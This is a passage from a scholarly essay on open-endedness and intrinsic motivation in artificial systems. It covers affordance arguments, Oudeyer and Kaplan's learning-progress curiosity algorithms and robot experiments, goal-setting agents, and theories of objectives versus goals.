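The second example that Guttenberg and colleagues use is the naming game, a model from linguistics in which a community settles which word stands for which concept. With N concepts and N words, there are N! ways to give each concept its own word. Let N be 5, with the concepts food, water, danger, nest and stay. Any of the five words can mean "food", which leaves four for "water", three for "danger", two for "nest" and one for "stay". The number of possible languages is

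5! = 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120

Every language lets its speakers say the same five things. A community that adopted a different one each year would have a new language every year for 120 years but would gain no new function. Unlike the silent DNA, the words have functions, but the differences between the languages do not. With 20 concepts there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ languages, and going through them at one per second would take more than five times the age of the universe, so this sort of novelty would never run out in practice. By contrast, a sixth concept, such as "tomorrow", would add a function, because speakers could use it to arrange something they could not arrange before.

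Guttenberg and colleagues conclude that new outcomes should depend on and extend earlier ones, as new technologies do. This requirement is useful only if the dependence is functional. Each copy of the silent DNA also depends on the copy before it, but a fishing net depends on string functionally, because the net works only if the string does.

### Whether anyone could list the uses of a screwdriver

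The biologist Stuart Kauffman and several co-authors argue that no list, and therefore no algorithm, can cover every new function. Kauffman and Roli start from affordances, a psychology term for what an object lets somebody do. A person can use a screwdriver to turn a screw, open a can of paint, wedge a door shut or scrape putty off a window. They can also tie it to a stick to spear fish, and rent out the spear for 5% of the catch.

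Kauffman and Roli make three claims about the uses of an object. First, the number of uses is indefinite and depends on what else exists. For example, nobody could have shorted an electrical connection with a screwdriver in 1265. Second, the uses have no natural order in which one leads to the next. Third, nobody can deduce one use from another, such as that an engine block's corners can crack coconuts from the fact that it makes a good paperweight. Kauffman and Roli infer that no mathematical theory built on sets can describe how new uses appear in evolution, because a set's members must be definite.

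Longo and colleagues apply the same reasoning to organisms. The swim bladder, an air sac that lets some fish float at a given depth, probably evolved from the lungs of earlier fish after water got into them. Nobody could have listed this use beforehand. Once the bladder existed, a worm or bacterium might evolve to live in it, so one new function made others possible. Physicists can usually state in advance which positions and speeds a billiard ball may have. Longo and colleagues argue that biologists cannot state in advance what may evolve, and that no law therefore determines the course of evolution.

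Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, extend the argument to computers. They argue that an algorithm cannot identify and exploit new affordances, while an organism can because it has goals of its own. They conclude that attempts to create truly open-ended evolution with algorithms are "doomed to fail".

*Beyond Reductionism Twice* (2013) claims in a single sentence that no algorithm can list all the uses of a screwdriver, and that generally no algorithm can find even one new use. The second claim does not follow from the first, and this is the weak point of the argument. Logicians have proved that no program can list all the truths of arithmetic without also listing falsehoods, but a program can easily keep printing new truths forever.

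A search needs a way to generate actions and a way to tell whether the result is worth keeping, but it does not need a list of uses. Suppose a robot arm has six joints with ten positions each, which gives a million postures, and an action is a sequence of ten postures. A programmer could specify all 10⁶⁰ possible actions with a short rule that does not mention fishing. If the robot happens to spear a fish by jabbing a screwdriver into a stream, and its learning rule favours whatever brings food, it will do this more often. Spearing fish is then a function of the screwdriver that nobody listed. Blind trial and error would take far too long with 10⁶⁰ actions, so the search has to build on partial successes, as evolution presumably did when feathers that slowed a fall became wings.

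Robots have done modest versions of this. In *Self-organized control for musculoskeletal robots* (2016), a controller came to shake a half-filled bottle and swing a pendulum in a circle through the way the objects responded to its movements. *Developing Intelligent Robots that Grasp Affordance* assumes, as part of its proposed design, that insights into unfamiliar uses must be computable from the structure of memories, but does not show this. Language models can also propose uses directly. One prompt in *CreativityBench* (2026) calls for six uses of a part of an object, from the normal to the desperate, and the conditions under which each would fail. Such answers are weaker evidence, because the model's training text may already describe the same uses.

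Kauffman and Roli anticipate a related objection, that evolution might be a path through an enormous space of physical states. They reply that we would need to know the relevant variables in advance, whereas we recognise a heart as a heart only after it has evolved. That may well be true, and it would limit what a biologist can predict, but it would not prevent a process from reaching the heart without anyone predicting it.

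Part of the argument still holds for simulations. A simulated screwdriver that has only a shape and a weight can wedge a door, but it can never short a circuit, because the simulation contains no electricity. The programmer's choice of physics therefore limits which functions any search can find. But this limit has little to do with objectives. Renting out the spear is a new use that serves the old goal of getting fish. And if Roli and colleagues were right about algorithms, rewriting its own objective would not help a program, because it would still be an algorithm.

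### What a finite experiment can show

Banzhaf and colleagues distinguish theoretical open-endedness, which would continue for ever, from effective open-endedness, in which a system still has room for further open-ended events. They conjecture that no finite system made of discrete parts can be open-ended in the theoretical sense, partly because each new level of organisation requires many more parts. If every entity consists of 100 entities from the level below, an entity six levels up contains 100⁶, or a trillion, basic parts. A computer soon runs out of memory, and the Earth eventually runs out of matter. They describe even life as open-ended only "so far".

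An experiment can therefore support a claim about a period of time. Hughes and colleagues define a system as finitely open-ended if it stays novel and learnable up to some time horizon. Suppose researchers watch two systems for 10,000 steps. The first has produced 10 × log₁₀(t) new functions by step t, which makes 40, and it is slowing down. The second produces one every 100 steps, which makes 100, and shows no sign of slowing. Most people would expect the second to be endless. But suppose it stops for good at step 100,000, with 1,000 functions, while the first continues by its formula forever. Only the first is endless, and it would need 10¹⁰⁰ steps to reach 1,000 functions. So a short run can mislead people about which system is endless, and the endless one may not be the one they want.

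Stalled runs have a similar weakness as evidence. If new functions arrived at random at an average rate of three per 10,000 generations, a stretch of that length would contain none about 5% of the time (e⁻³ ≈ 0.05). An empty stretch is good evidence that the rate is currently below three per 10,000, but it does not show that the rate is zero or that it will stay low after some rare change, such as the first animal that glides.

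Researchers can learn more by varying the size of the system than by running it longer. If a world with twice the memory and space keeps producing new functions for much longer, the smaller world probably ran out of room. If both stop after the same few functions, a lack of room did not stop them, and researchers can then change the objective, the source of variation or the physics, one at a time.

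## Oudeyer and Kaplan's account of curiosity

To teach a robot one task, a programmer can write a reward for it and prepare easier versions of the task as lessons. Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007), in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, point out that this is impractical for a robot that should eventually learn thousands of tasks. Programmers also often misjudge which version of a task will be easier for a machine. Infants choose what to play with, and may well prefer a bunch of keys to the toy an adult picked out for them. Oudeyer and colleagues therefore wanted a single reward that would lead a robot from one activity to the next, and they took the idea from the psychology of curiosity.

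### Exploration without a bodily need

*On what motivates us* describes two findings about exploration that did not fit Clark Hull's theory of drives. Hungry rats withstood painful electric shocks to explore a new place, and rhesus monkeys worked at a puzzle that brought no reward and met no biological need. Robert White objected that exploring does not correct any disturbance in the body. Adding a drive to explore did not answer his objection, because such a drive would have no deficit to reduce.

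White proposed a motivation he called "effectance". Ryan, Bradshaw and Deci (2019) describe it as the idea that much behaviour is directed toward having effects on one's environment. They find an earlier version in Robert Woodworth, who wrote in 1918 about the pleasure of being a cause. A toddler who flips a light switch twenty times in a row is an example.

Other psychologists applied the idea of balance to the mind instead of the body. Leon Festinger argued in 1957 that people act to reduce conflicts between their existing ideas and what they perceive, and Jerome Kagan later proposed that reducing uncertainty is a primary human motive. On these accounts, curiosity is homeostatic, so someone who could predict everything in a dark, quiet room should be content to stay there. Critics replied that people often increase their uncertainty on purpose, for example by opening a detective novel or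 traveling to an unfamiliar city.

Daniel Berlyne, who studied curiosity from the 1950s onwards, observed that the most rewarding situations have an intermediate level of novelty, between the familiar and the completely new. He also listed properties that make something worth exploring, including novelty, surprisingness, incongruity, complexity and ambiguity. He called these "collative" because each depends on collating, or comparing, pieces of information. For example, a red ball is novel only in comparison with the balls that a child has already seen.

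Oudeyer and Kaplan base their definition of intrinsic motivation on such comparisons. Each of a robot's sensors supplies a stream of numbers. A reward for unexpected numbers is intrinsic, even if one of the streams comes from the battery, but a reward for high numbers from the battery is not intrinsic, because it depends on that stream representing energy.

### Intrinsic and internal motivation

Roboticists sometimes use "intrinsic" to mean "internal", and Oudeyer and Kaplan use the example of a child's homework to show why this is a mistake. If a child does his homework to avoid punishment by his parents, his motivation is external, because the punishment comes from outside, and extrinsic, because he works for the sake of something else. If he works because he believes it will get him his dream job, his motivation is internal but still extrinsic. His motivation is intrinsic only if he enjoys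 the homework itself, perhaps because he finds the mathematics as much fun as a video game.

A motivation could also be external and intrinsic, because "internal" describes where a reward comes from and "intrinsic" describes what it depends on. Oudeyer, Gottlieb and Lopes (2016), in *Intrinsic motivation, curiosity, and learning*, mention that a game or an adult could supply the information about a learner's progress. If a game gave points for improvement, the points would come from outside the player but depend on a comparison between past and present performance, so they would count as intrinsic under the definition based on Berlyne. Psychologists who define intrinsic motivation as doing something for its own sake would not call the motivation intrinsic if the player was playing only for the points.

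An internal reward is no evidence that a system chooses its own objective. An animal's hunger and a robot's measurement of its own battery are both internal, but neither the animal nor the robot chose to make them the basis of its reward.

### Three families of reward

Oudeyer and Kaplan (2007), in *What is intrinsic motivation?*, argue that the psychological theories were too imprecise to implement and sometimes inconsistent with one another. They replace them with a typology of rewards that a programmer could code. The typology has three families, which differ in what the robot compares.

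**Knowledge-based rewards** compare what happens with what the robot expected. The simplest formula for novelty seeking is

r = C × (1 − P)

where P is the robot's estimate of how probable the event was and C is a constant. With C = 1, an event that the robot expects nine times out of ten earns 0.1, and one that it expects once in a hundred times earns 0.99.

The formula for seeking prediction errors, r = C × E, can give a small reward for a rare event. A ball stopping at exactly 1.43 metres may be very rare, but if the robot predicted 1.40 metres, the error E is tiny.

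Berlyne's intermediate novelty needs a target level of error, E*:

r = C₁ × e^(−C₂ × (E − E*)²)

The reward is highest when the error equals E* and falls on either side. With E* = 0.5, C₁ = 1 and C₂ = 10, an error of 0.5 gives a reward of 1, an error of 0.9 gives about 0.2, and an error of 0.02 gives about 0.1. Oudeyer and Kaplan object that an engineer has to guess the target E*, and that one target may not suit every kind of experience. The target is also a set point, like the 20 °C on a thermostat. A robot that found a source of mild noise that kept its average error near 0.5 could stay there indefinitely, getting a high reward without learning anything.

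Learning progress avoids the need for a target by rewarding the fall in error:

r = (average error earlier) − (average error now)

If the robot's average error with the ball falls from 0.60 to 0.30, its reward is 0.30. The robot therefore tends to become interested in moderately difficult things, because it can make no progress on what it already knows or cannot learn. Oudeyer, Gottlieb and Lopes give the example of an infant who can learn to predict how her hand will move when she moves her arm. The walls are too easy to predict, and the colour of the next car to pass the window is new each time but impossible to learn to predict.

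A related formula rewards a fall in entropy, which measures how uncertain the robot is about what will happen. If the robot assigns equal probability to two outcomes, the entropy is ln 2, or about 0.69. If it then learns that one of them happens 90% of the time, the entropy falls to about 0.33 and the reward is about 0.37. Oddly, a robot that starts with the 90% estimate and learns that the true figure is 50% gets a reward of about −0.37, although it has learned just as much.

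**Competence-based rewards** compare the goals a robot sets itself with what it achieves. Competence differs from the ability to predict, since a spectator at a tennis match may be able to predict where a serve will land without being able to serve. One possible reward is proportional to how far the robot misses its goal, but such a robot would favour impossible goals, such as jumping over the house. A reward for getting closer to the goal over time, like the one that makes a robot practise rolling a ball to the window, is more useful. It stops when the robot has mastered the goal and also when the robot is making no progress.

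**Morphological rewards** compare several streams of information at the same moment, without using anything the robot has learned. One such reward, for synchrony, is high when many sensors change together, as when a robot sees a mouth move and hears a voice in time with it.

### Fixed and adaptive motivation

Oudeyer and Kaplan also distinguish fixed from adaptive motivation. An adaptive motivation gives the same situation a different value at different points in the robot's development, while a fixed one does not. The reward for synchrony is typically fixed. A talking face is as rewarding on the hundredth day as on the first if the mouth and voice match equally well. Knowledge-based and competence-based rewards are typically adaptive, because the robot's predictions or skills improve.

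This distinction is separate from the one between homeostatic and heterostatic motivation, though the two are easy to confuse. A heterostatic drive keeps pushing the system out of its habits. The reward for familiarity, r = C / E, is adaptive because a situation becomes more rewarding as the robot learns to predict it, but it is still homeostatic because this change makes the robot more attached to the situation.

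| What the robot seeks | Fixed or adaptive? | Where could it get stuck? |
|---|---|---|
| Improbable events | Adaptive | With noise that has many possible outcomes |
| Large prediction errors | Adaptive | With the strongest noise |
| Errors near a target | Adaptive | With noise of about the target strength |
| Learning progress | Adaptive | Nowhere for long, while it can still learn something |
| Familiar situations | Adaptive | With whatever it predicts best |
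| Synchrony | Fixed | With the best-matched signals |

"Adaptive" refers here to the numbers that go into the formula, which the robot's learning changes, and not to the formula.

### The noise trap

The simplest curious robots choose the action for which they expect the largest prediction error. Oudeyer and colleagues note that this works well when the robot can learn everything around it and any noise is the same everywhere, but it can go badly wrong outside the laboratory. In their example, a robot might discover that it bounces unpredictably when it runs fast into a wall. The bounce obeys the laws of mechanics, but the robot would need perfect knowledge of the wall and its own body to predict it. It might therefore keep running into the wall, which would teach it nothing and could damage it.

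Rewarding progress is the obvious remedy, but the robot has to measure progress correctly. Suppose it compares its latest errors with the ones just before, even when it has changed activities. If it turned from leaves blowing in the wind, where its error is 0.90, to a white wall, where its error is 0.02, it would record progress of 0.88 without learning anything. It would be rewarded for switching activities and have little reason to practise any of them.

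Jürgen Schmidhuber, who proposed a reward for learning progress in 1991, compared the robot's error in one situation just before and just after it learned from that situation. This solves the problem of comparing leaves with walls, but it fails with a learner that only memorises each example. That learner would appear to improve even on pure noise, because it could repeat the last thing it saw. The method is also sensitive to chance variation in a single observation.

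### Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity

Oudeyer and colleagues solved both problems by measuring progress over many attempts within a group of similar situations. They called their algorithm Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity. It repeats the following steps:

1. **Predict.** The robot combines its current sensor readings with the action it is about to take, and predicts its next sensor readings.
2. **Record the error.** It acts, compares the result with the prediction, and adds the squared error to a list.
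3. **Split the space.** All possible combinations of sensor readings and actions start out in a single region. When a region contains too many examples, the robot divides it in two. It tries different cuts, such as "head turned more than halfway to the left", and picks the one that makes the outcomes on each side as similar to one another as possible. Each new region gets its own predictor and inherits the old list of errors.
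4. **Estimate progress.** For each region, the robot typically averages the last 25 errors and subtracts this from the same average as it stood 15 errors earlier.
5. **Choose.** The robot considers a sample of possible actions, finds the region to which each belongs, and usually takes the action whose region has shown the most recent progress. The rest of the time, typically 35%, it acts at random.

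The regions let the robot group related experiences without being told, for example, that biting is a different activity from looking around. As a deliberate simplification, the errors concern only what happens next. The robot maximises the progress it expects from its next action, so it would not cross a boring corridor to reach an interesting room. For this reason, Oudeyer and colleagues expected later versions to need more elaborate reinforcement learning.

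### Choosing between four activities

Kaplan and Oudeyer explain the algorithm with an idealised case in which a robot has four activities with different learning curves. The numbers below are an example. The robot is in its room with the tree outside the window, a bare wall, a ball and some blocks, and has tried each activity for a while.

| Activity | Average error, earlier | Average error, now | Progress |
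|---|---|---|---|
| Watching leaves in the wind | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Looking at the wall | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Rolling the ball | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Stacking the blocks | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 |

A robot that seeks errors chooses the leaves, because their error of 0.90 is the highest. It keeps choosing them because that error does not fall. If somebody closes the curtains, the robot will practise with the blocks until its error there falls below 0.30, then switch to the ball. Seeking errors would then teach it both skills, so the problem is the combination of the rule and the noise.

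A robot that seeks progress chooses the ball. Suppose its error there falls to 0.14 in one period and to 0.08 in the next. Its progress is 0.16 in the first period, still above the 0.10 it last recorded for the blocks, but only 0.06 in the second, so it switches to the blocks. It leaves the ball before fully mastering it because its progress there has slowed, not because the blocks have become more interesting.

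Random actions keep the robot from giving up on stacking too early. Stacking might take 50 attempts before the errors start to fall, and a robot that only followed its estimates would stop long before that. If 35% of its actions are random and spread evenly over the four activities, about 9% of all its actions will be random ones with the blocks. It would then reach 50 attempts after roughly 570 actions, even if its estimates had never favored the blocks.

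Noise can still affect the robot's choices. If individual errors at the window typically differ from their average by 0.2, chance will typically move the robot's estimate of progress there by about 0.04 in either direction. This is small compared with the 0.30 from the ball. But once the real progress in every activity is below 0.04, the robot will sometimes go back to the leaves because of a lucky run of predictions. In a finite room, chance may eventually be the only cause of what looks like renewed curiosity.

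### A simulated robot and a noisy toy

Oudeyer and colleagues first tested the algorithm on a simulated robot with two wheels and a toy that responded to sounds. The robot chose its wheel speeds and the pitch of a sound, then predicted its distance from the toy. At some pitches the toy moved randomly, which made the distance impossible to predict. At others it jumped to the robot, so the distance was always close to zero. In a third range the toy stopped, and the distance depended on the wheel speeds in a complicated but learnable way.

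The robot acted randomly for about 250 steps. It concentrated next on the easy pitches, then switched to the ones that made the toy stop. It consistently avoided the pitches that made the toy move randomly.

Oudeyer and colleagues compared this progress-seeking robot with one that acted at random and one that sought large errors, testing how well each could predict the toy in the complicated but learnable range. At first the random robot did best, because a third of its experience was in that range while the progress-seeking robot was still exploring the easy sounds. The progress-seeking robot overtook it after about 3,000 actions. Over 100 repetitions, it reached its final level of accuracy about 2.6 times faster than the random robot. Its advantage in final accuracy was smaller. In a typical run, its mean squared error levelled off at about 0.090, compared with 0.096 for the random robot.

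The levelling off of the robots' learning is as important for endless novelty as the speed at which they learned. Both robots eventually ran out of things to learn about the toy, although the one driven by curiosity did so sooner.

### A robot on a play mat

For the Playground Experiment, the same researchers put a Sony AIBO, a small dog-like robot, on a baby's play mat. The robot could turn its head, hit things with a front leg, and crouch and bite. For each action, it chose up to five numbers, such as the strength and angle of a blow. Its three sensors detected whether an object was visible, whether something was in its mouth, and whether something was swinging in front of it. It had no built-in knowledge that biting works only on some objects or that it has to face a toy to detect it swinging. Each action took about a second, and the toys came to rest before the next one. A run lasted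 most of a day.

In a typical run, the robot's interests developed in this order:

- It acted at random and rarely touched anything.
- It stopped biting and hitting and just looked around.
- It bit in all directions, then hit out in all directions.
- It looked around one of the toys, as the toy went in and out of view.
- It bit the toy that it could bite.
- It hit the toy that it could hit.

Oudeyer and colleagues explain much of this order by the number of things the robot has to control. Looking takes two numbers, biting takes three and hitting takes four, including the two needed to look in the right direction. The robot usually progresses faster on simpler skills at first, so it practises them first.

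Because each run took so long, the researchers recorded several thousand of the robot's actions, trained a model to imitate its surroundings, and ran the algorithm 200 times on the model. Every run included a period of frequent successful biting, and 78% included one of frequent successful hitting. The full sequence, in which the robot looked around first and made undirected bites and blows before accurate ones, appeared in 34% of runs. In some runs, the robot hit before it bit. The same rule can therefore lead to different histories, depending partly on chance.

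Kaplan and Oudeyer described a version that added sounds and a second robot, which played the part of an adult. The second robot imitated the learner's sounds if the learner looked at it while making them. Over about half a day, the learner went from random movements to trying out its body parts one at a time, then to biting a toy elephant's ear and hitting a hanging toy. It ended by making sounds at the other robot and listening to the replies. Nobody had programmed an interest in conversation, but the learner could learn to predict the replies, and by then it had made most of its progress with the toys.

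These experiments show that one fixed rule can lead a robot through several skills that nobody specified as targets, but not that the robot would keep learning new ones. The researchers chose the movements, the sensors and the toys, and on this mat there was little left to discover after the last item in the sequence.

### The robot that found walking

In *From hardware and software to kernels and envelopes*, Kaplan and Oudeyer describe a four-legged robot that learned to walk under the same kind of rule. For each motor, it chose how fast, how far and with what timing the joint would swing back and forth. It then tried to predict how the image from its head camera would change.

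For about the first half-hour, the robot's legs wobbled and it mostly stayed where it was. The picture hardly changed, so its predictions were nearly perfect and it had nothing to learn. Then one set of movements happened to produce a slight step, usually backwards, and the prediction error rose. As the robot tried similar movements, the error began to fall, and this progress kept it exploring different ways of moving backwards. Some of these made it turn, which gave it something else to learn once it could walk backwards well. After about three hours, it had typically found ways to walk forwards, backwards and sideways and to turn left and right.

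The robot never had the objective of walking. Kaplan and Oudeyer suggest that a robot rewarded for approaching an object might never have learned to walk backwards or spin, since neither would have helped. However, the choice of movements made walking easier to discover, because legs that swing regularly are much closer to a gait than legs that can move in any way. The robot found only walking gaits, and Kaplan and Oudeyer did not know whether it could have discovered others, such as trotting.

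On the causal-role account, walking became a new function of the legs as soon as they contributed to the robot's capacity to move around. The selected-effect account is harder to apply, because it depends on why the robot kept the behaviour. The robot repeated its early steps because they improved its predictions, and this reward disappears as it masters them. It may remember how to walk, but curiosity alone gives it no lasting reason to walk. The case for calling walking a function would be stronger if the robot went on to use it for something else, such as reaching a new toy.

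### Agents that set their own goals

In Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity, the robot chooses actions that should improve its predictions, without aiming for a particular outcome. Researchers call an agent that generates and pursues its own goals "autotelic", from the Greek for "self" and "goal". The psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi had used the word for activities that people find rewarding in themselves when the challenge suits their skill.

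In *Active Learning of Inverse Models with Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration in Robots*, Baranes and Oudeyer (2013) used competence progress to choose a robot's goals. They found that this can be significantly faster than exploring movements directly, especially when many movements have the same result. For example, if an arm has a million possible postures and its goals are to touch each of the 100 squares on a board, an average of 10,000 postures could correspond to each square. A robot that explores postures may spend hours finding new ways to touch the same square, while one that explores goals can try the next square once it has found one good way to touch the first.

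Goals can also be about other agents. Oudeyer, Gottlieb and Lopes describe a simulated learner with a realistic model of the human vocal tract. It chose between imitating a caretaker's sounds and exploring its own, depending on which had recently led to more progress. At first the caretaker's speech was too difficult, so the learner mostly explored by itself. It learned to produce a voice, then to vary it, and then to make simple syllables. As it became more skilled, imitation began to lead to progress, and the speech around it had more influence on what it practised.

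A robot with a board of 100 squares can keep a separate record of its progress on each. This becomes impractical when the goals are sentences, because an agent may have tens of thousands to choose from and will never try most of them. *MAGELLAN* (2025), by Gaven, Carta, Romac and colleagues, addresses this problem for agents controlled by a language model. The agent learns to estimate its chance of success from the wording of a goal, then compares this estimate with one from an older version of the same estimator. It treats the size of the difference as its learning progress, so it practises goals on which it is improving and goals it is starting to forget.

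The language model improves on separate records because it already represents similar goals in similar ways. In the text world used for the tests, an agent that is getting better at growing one plant can predict progress with another that it has not tried. Of the methods compared, only *MAGELLAN* let the agent fully master a large, changing set of goals.

An agent of this kind selects its goals but does not necessarily invent them. In *MAGELLAN*, the experimenters supplied the set of possible goals and changed it during the test, and in the board example, the 100 squares are there from the start. Once the agent has mastered all the available goals, it would need a source of new ones or would have to build new environments for itself.

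### What changes and what stays fixed

As a progress-seeking robot learns, its predictions improve, its regions divide, and its interests move from one activity to another. If it sets goals, these change too. But it computes its reward in the same way throughout. In Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity, the robot also does not choose how many errors it averages or what proportion of its actions are random.

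Kaplan and Oudeyer call the part that stays the same a "stable kernel". They compare it to somebody in a control room full of unlabelled buttons and dials. The operator would do better to notice which buttons they are starting to understand, and concentrate on those, than to press buttons at random. This strategy doesn't depend on what the room controls. Similarly, the kernel can run on different robots, and it doesn't normally include a robot's memories or learned predictions.

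The things the kernel controls can also change. Kaplan and Oudeyer fitted their four-legged robot with a pen holder, a small scooter and a helmet with a finger on it, each of which gave it a new set of movements to explore. They suggest that a robot that has learned to walk could use walking as a single step in learning something else, such as how to move while holding a blanket in its mouth. They write that this process "could continue endlessly", which would mean that the robot kept gaining new functions under a fixed objective. But they say that nobody had yet shown that a single kernel could do all of this. It would have to turn mastered skills into habits and switch between levels of skill, which their experiments with single activities had not required.

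The rule is an objective even though the robot never reaches it, because the standard for judging the robot's actions is as fixed as a thermostat's set point. Oudeyer and colleagues compare their algorithm to the drives that maintain an animal's food or heat, but the robot has to keep its learning progress as high as possible rather than at a particular level.

More recent work goes further in making other motives serve a fixed intrinsic objective. *How Intrinsic Motivation Underlies Embodied Open-Ended Behavior* (2026) treats extrinsic rewards as a means of maximising an intrinsic objective, such as entropy. An animal would then look for food because it can do more when it is alive and fed. Its goals could change from hour to hour while still serving the same objective.

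Oudeyer and colleagues thought a complex set of drives was more likely to explain a child's development than learning progress alone. Their algorithm can combine learning progress with other rewards, such as one for a full battery, in a weighted sum. A robot with a low battery may then stop playing and go to its charger, but its objective is still the same weighted sum. The objective would change only if something changed the weights or the rewards themselves.

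## Changing goals under an unchanging objective

The phrase "changes its goals" may mean only that a system switches activities, as the robot does when it stops playing to recharge, or it may mean that the system has replaced the standard it uses to evaluate everything it does.

### Four kinds of change

Suppose a robot's objective is to master as many projects as it can. It keeps a list of projects and always works on the one where it has recently made the most learning progress. At least four things about the robot could change.

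| What changes | Example | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| The goal, within a fixed list | It turns from rolling the ball to stacking two blocks | The list, the rule for picking goals and the objective |
| The list of goals | It adds "balance the ball on three blocks" | The rule and the objective |
| The rule for picking goals | It starts to pick the project it has neglected longest, because it masters more projects that way | The objective |
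| The objective | It scores its weeks by how much a second robot has learned | None of these, necessarily |

Learning progress was the objective in the experiments with curious robots, but here it is only a method, so the robot can stop using it and go on counting mastered projects as before.

A list can also appear to grow when the robot is only working through possibilities that were there from the start. If it has five different blocks and may propose any tower it can build from them, there are 5 towers of one block, 20 of two, 60 of three, 120 of four and 120 of five. The space of goals therefore contains 325 towers, however slowly the robot proposes them. The robot needs something like a sixth block, or a way to detect a property of towers that it could not detect before, for the space to grow.

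### Choosing ends and building sensors

Ackoff (1971), in *Towards a System of Systems Concepts*, classified systems according to which parts of their behaviour can vary. A thermostat has one outcome and one reaction to each temperature. An electronic rat in a maze also has one outcome, getting out, but it can try different turns, and it improves if it has a memory. Ackoff calls a computer that plays tic-tac-toe and checkers purposive, because it has several goals with a common property, winning. It chooses its moves, but someone usually tells it which game to play.

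A *purposeful* system, such as a human being, can change its goals "under constant conditions", so it selects its ends as well as its means. Ackoff and Fred Emery published a book about these systems, *On Purposeful Systems*, in 1972. Whether a system meets the definition depends on what the observer counts as a condition, and Ackoff accepts that the researcher decides which properties make up a system's state. The robot that rotates between the ball, the blocks and the window looks purposeful to an observer who sees only the room, because nothing there has changed when it leaves the ball for the blocks. It doesn't look purposeful to an observer who can read its internal clocks, because those have changed, and each set of readings produces one goal. A robot that chose between two projects by tossing a coin would also meet the definition, although few people would say it had a will.

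Ackoff's classification also includes ideal-seeking systems, which matter more for endless novelty. An ideal is an outcome that nobody can reach but that a system can approach without limit, such as observation without error. Ackoff uses "objective" for something attainable in the long run, such as graduating from school, so his "ideal" is nearer to a top-level standard. Each time an ideal-seeking system reaches a goal, it chooses another that is closer to the ideal. Suppose that a laboratory halves its measurement error every ten years. Its ideal never changes, but it will always have a next goal, and it may have to replace its rulers with microscopes, then replace those with lasers. An unreachable ideal doesn't guarantee that new instruments will keep coming, because that depends on physics and ingenuity.

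New instruments also matter because a system can aim only for changes it can detect. A robot without a heat sensor cannot aim to warm the room. Cariani (1998) describes devices that could escape this limit by building their own sensors. His example is an electrochemical device from the late 1950s by the British cyberneticist Gordon Pask. Vibrations from outside passed into a liquid containing platinum electrodes and filaments, and the filaments could develop into a detector that nobody had designed. Cariani says the device found its own "relevance criteria", the features of the world that were relevant to some task.

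These are not criteria of success. In Cariani's scheme, evaluative mechanisms measure how well the device performs, and the results guide the construction of its sensors. The immune system works similarly. It keeps producing new antibodies, which act as molecular sensors, and multiplies those that bind best to the invader. It can therefore acquire a sensor for a molecule that no ancestor ever met while selecting all its sensors by the same standard. His later outline, *The functional organization of self-constructing observer-actors*, distinguishes gradual tuning, switching between existing alternatives and creating new ones, all of which serve internal goals. Building a sensor can thus enlarge the space of possible goals, which most learning machines don't do, without changing the objective.

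### Does every goal need a higher goal?

Rubén Moreno-Bote and colleagues argue in *How Intrinsic Motivation Underlies Embodied Open-Ended Behavior* that changing goals require an objective that doesn't change. Suppose an animal has separate reward functions for food, water and play, each active only part of the time. Something has to determine which one is active. If another reward function does this, something has to determine when that one is active, and so on without end. They call this problem the "homungoalus", after the homunculus, the little man in the head who would need another little man in his own head.

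They propose a single top-level objective that is never switched off. Drives, such as thirst, sit below it, last for a while and can compete. Goals, such as walking to one of two wells, sit below the drives. When the animal reaches the well, its thirst goes away, but the objective remains and generates the next drive.

This argument assumes that only a goal or a reward can select a goal, but an outside event can also do so, as when somebody tells Ackoff's computer to play checkers. Shortening days can start a bird migrating without the bird having a higher goal by which it weighs migrating against staying. Birds respond to day length because those that responded differently left fewer descendants, but natural selection is not a goal that the bird has. *A Tale of Two Animats* (Albantakis, 2017) investigates what it takes to have goals by comparing two kinds of small neural network that evolved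 in the same simple environment. It examines their causal structure, which would be unnecessary if every evolved system automatically had the goal of being fit.

Competition between drives can also determine which goal an animal pursues. Suppose an animal's hunger is 7 and its thirst is 5, and the circuit for the stronger drive suppresses the other. The animal eats until its hunger drops below its thirst, and then it drinks. Moreno-Bote and colleagues describe a rival theory in which competing drives are at the top. "Obey the strongest drive" is a fixed rule but not an objective, because it doesn't score anything. The animal isn't trying to obey its strongest drive as well as possible, and nothing in the animal rates how well it does so.

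Other accounts describe less orderly arrangements of goals. In *A General Theory of Intelligence*, many goals coexist and their "resultant force" gives the system its direction, while new goals keep appearing and low-priority ones drop out when resources are short. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal directedness*, describe a network in which an agent may complete a goal and move on to another, persist with it, or abandon it. After finding a toy several times at place A, an infant who watches somebody hide it at place B often still reaches for A. Barandiaran and Rama attribute this well-known mistake to a breakdown in coordination within the network.

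A series of goals can even run in a circle. McCulloch (1945), in *A heterarchy of values determined by the topology of nervous nets*, considered an animal that prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. No scale of value can represent this, because it would need

value(A) > value(B) > value(C) > value(A)

and no number is greater than itself. Yet McCulloch showed that six neurons are enough to produce such preferences, if they form three circuits and each circuit inhibits the next one round. He also reported that experiments in aesthetics, economics and conditioning had found circular preferences under constant conditions. An animal with this wiring has a definite answer to every choice between two of the options, but no highest good from which the answers follow.

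The regress argument also doesn't establish that all series end in the same place, only that each one ends. Whatever ends a series today need not end it next year, because learning, ageing or injury can alter the circuits. Moreno-Bote and colleagues define an objective as "unique and immutable", so its permanence comes from their definition and not from the regress. The argument does establish that something unchosen determines which goal wins at any given moment, but a coin toss would also fit that description.

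### Keeping as many futures open as possible

A single objective may still explain behaviour well, even if logic does not require one. The main candidate in their review is the maximum occupancy principle, which Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2022), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, developed. An agent that follows it tries to have the widest possible variety of future actions and situations. The value of being in a state s is

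V(s) = E [ Σₜ γᵗ × ( H(action in sₜ) + α × H(next state after sₜ and aₜ) ) ]

Here t counts steps from now, starting at zero, and sₜ and aₜ are the state and action at step t. E is the average over all futures that could follow from s. The discount γ, between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less. With γ = 0.9, step 10 counts about a third as much as step 0.

H is again entropy, or uncertainty:

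H = −Σ p × ln p

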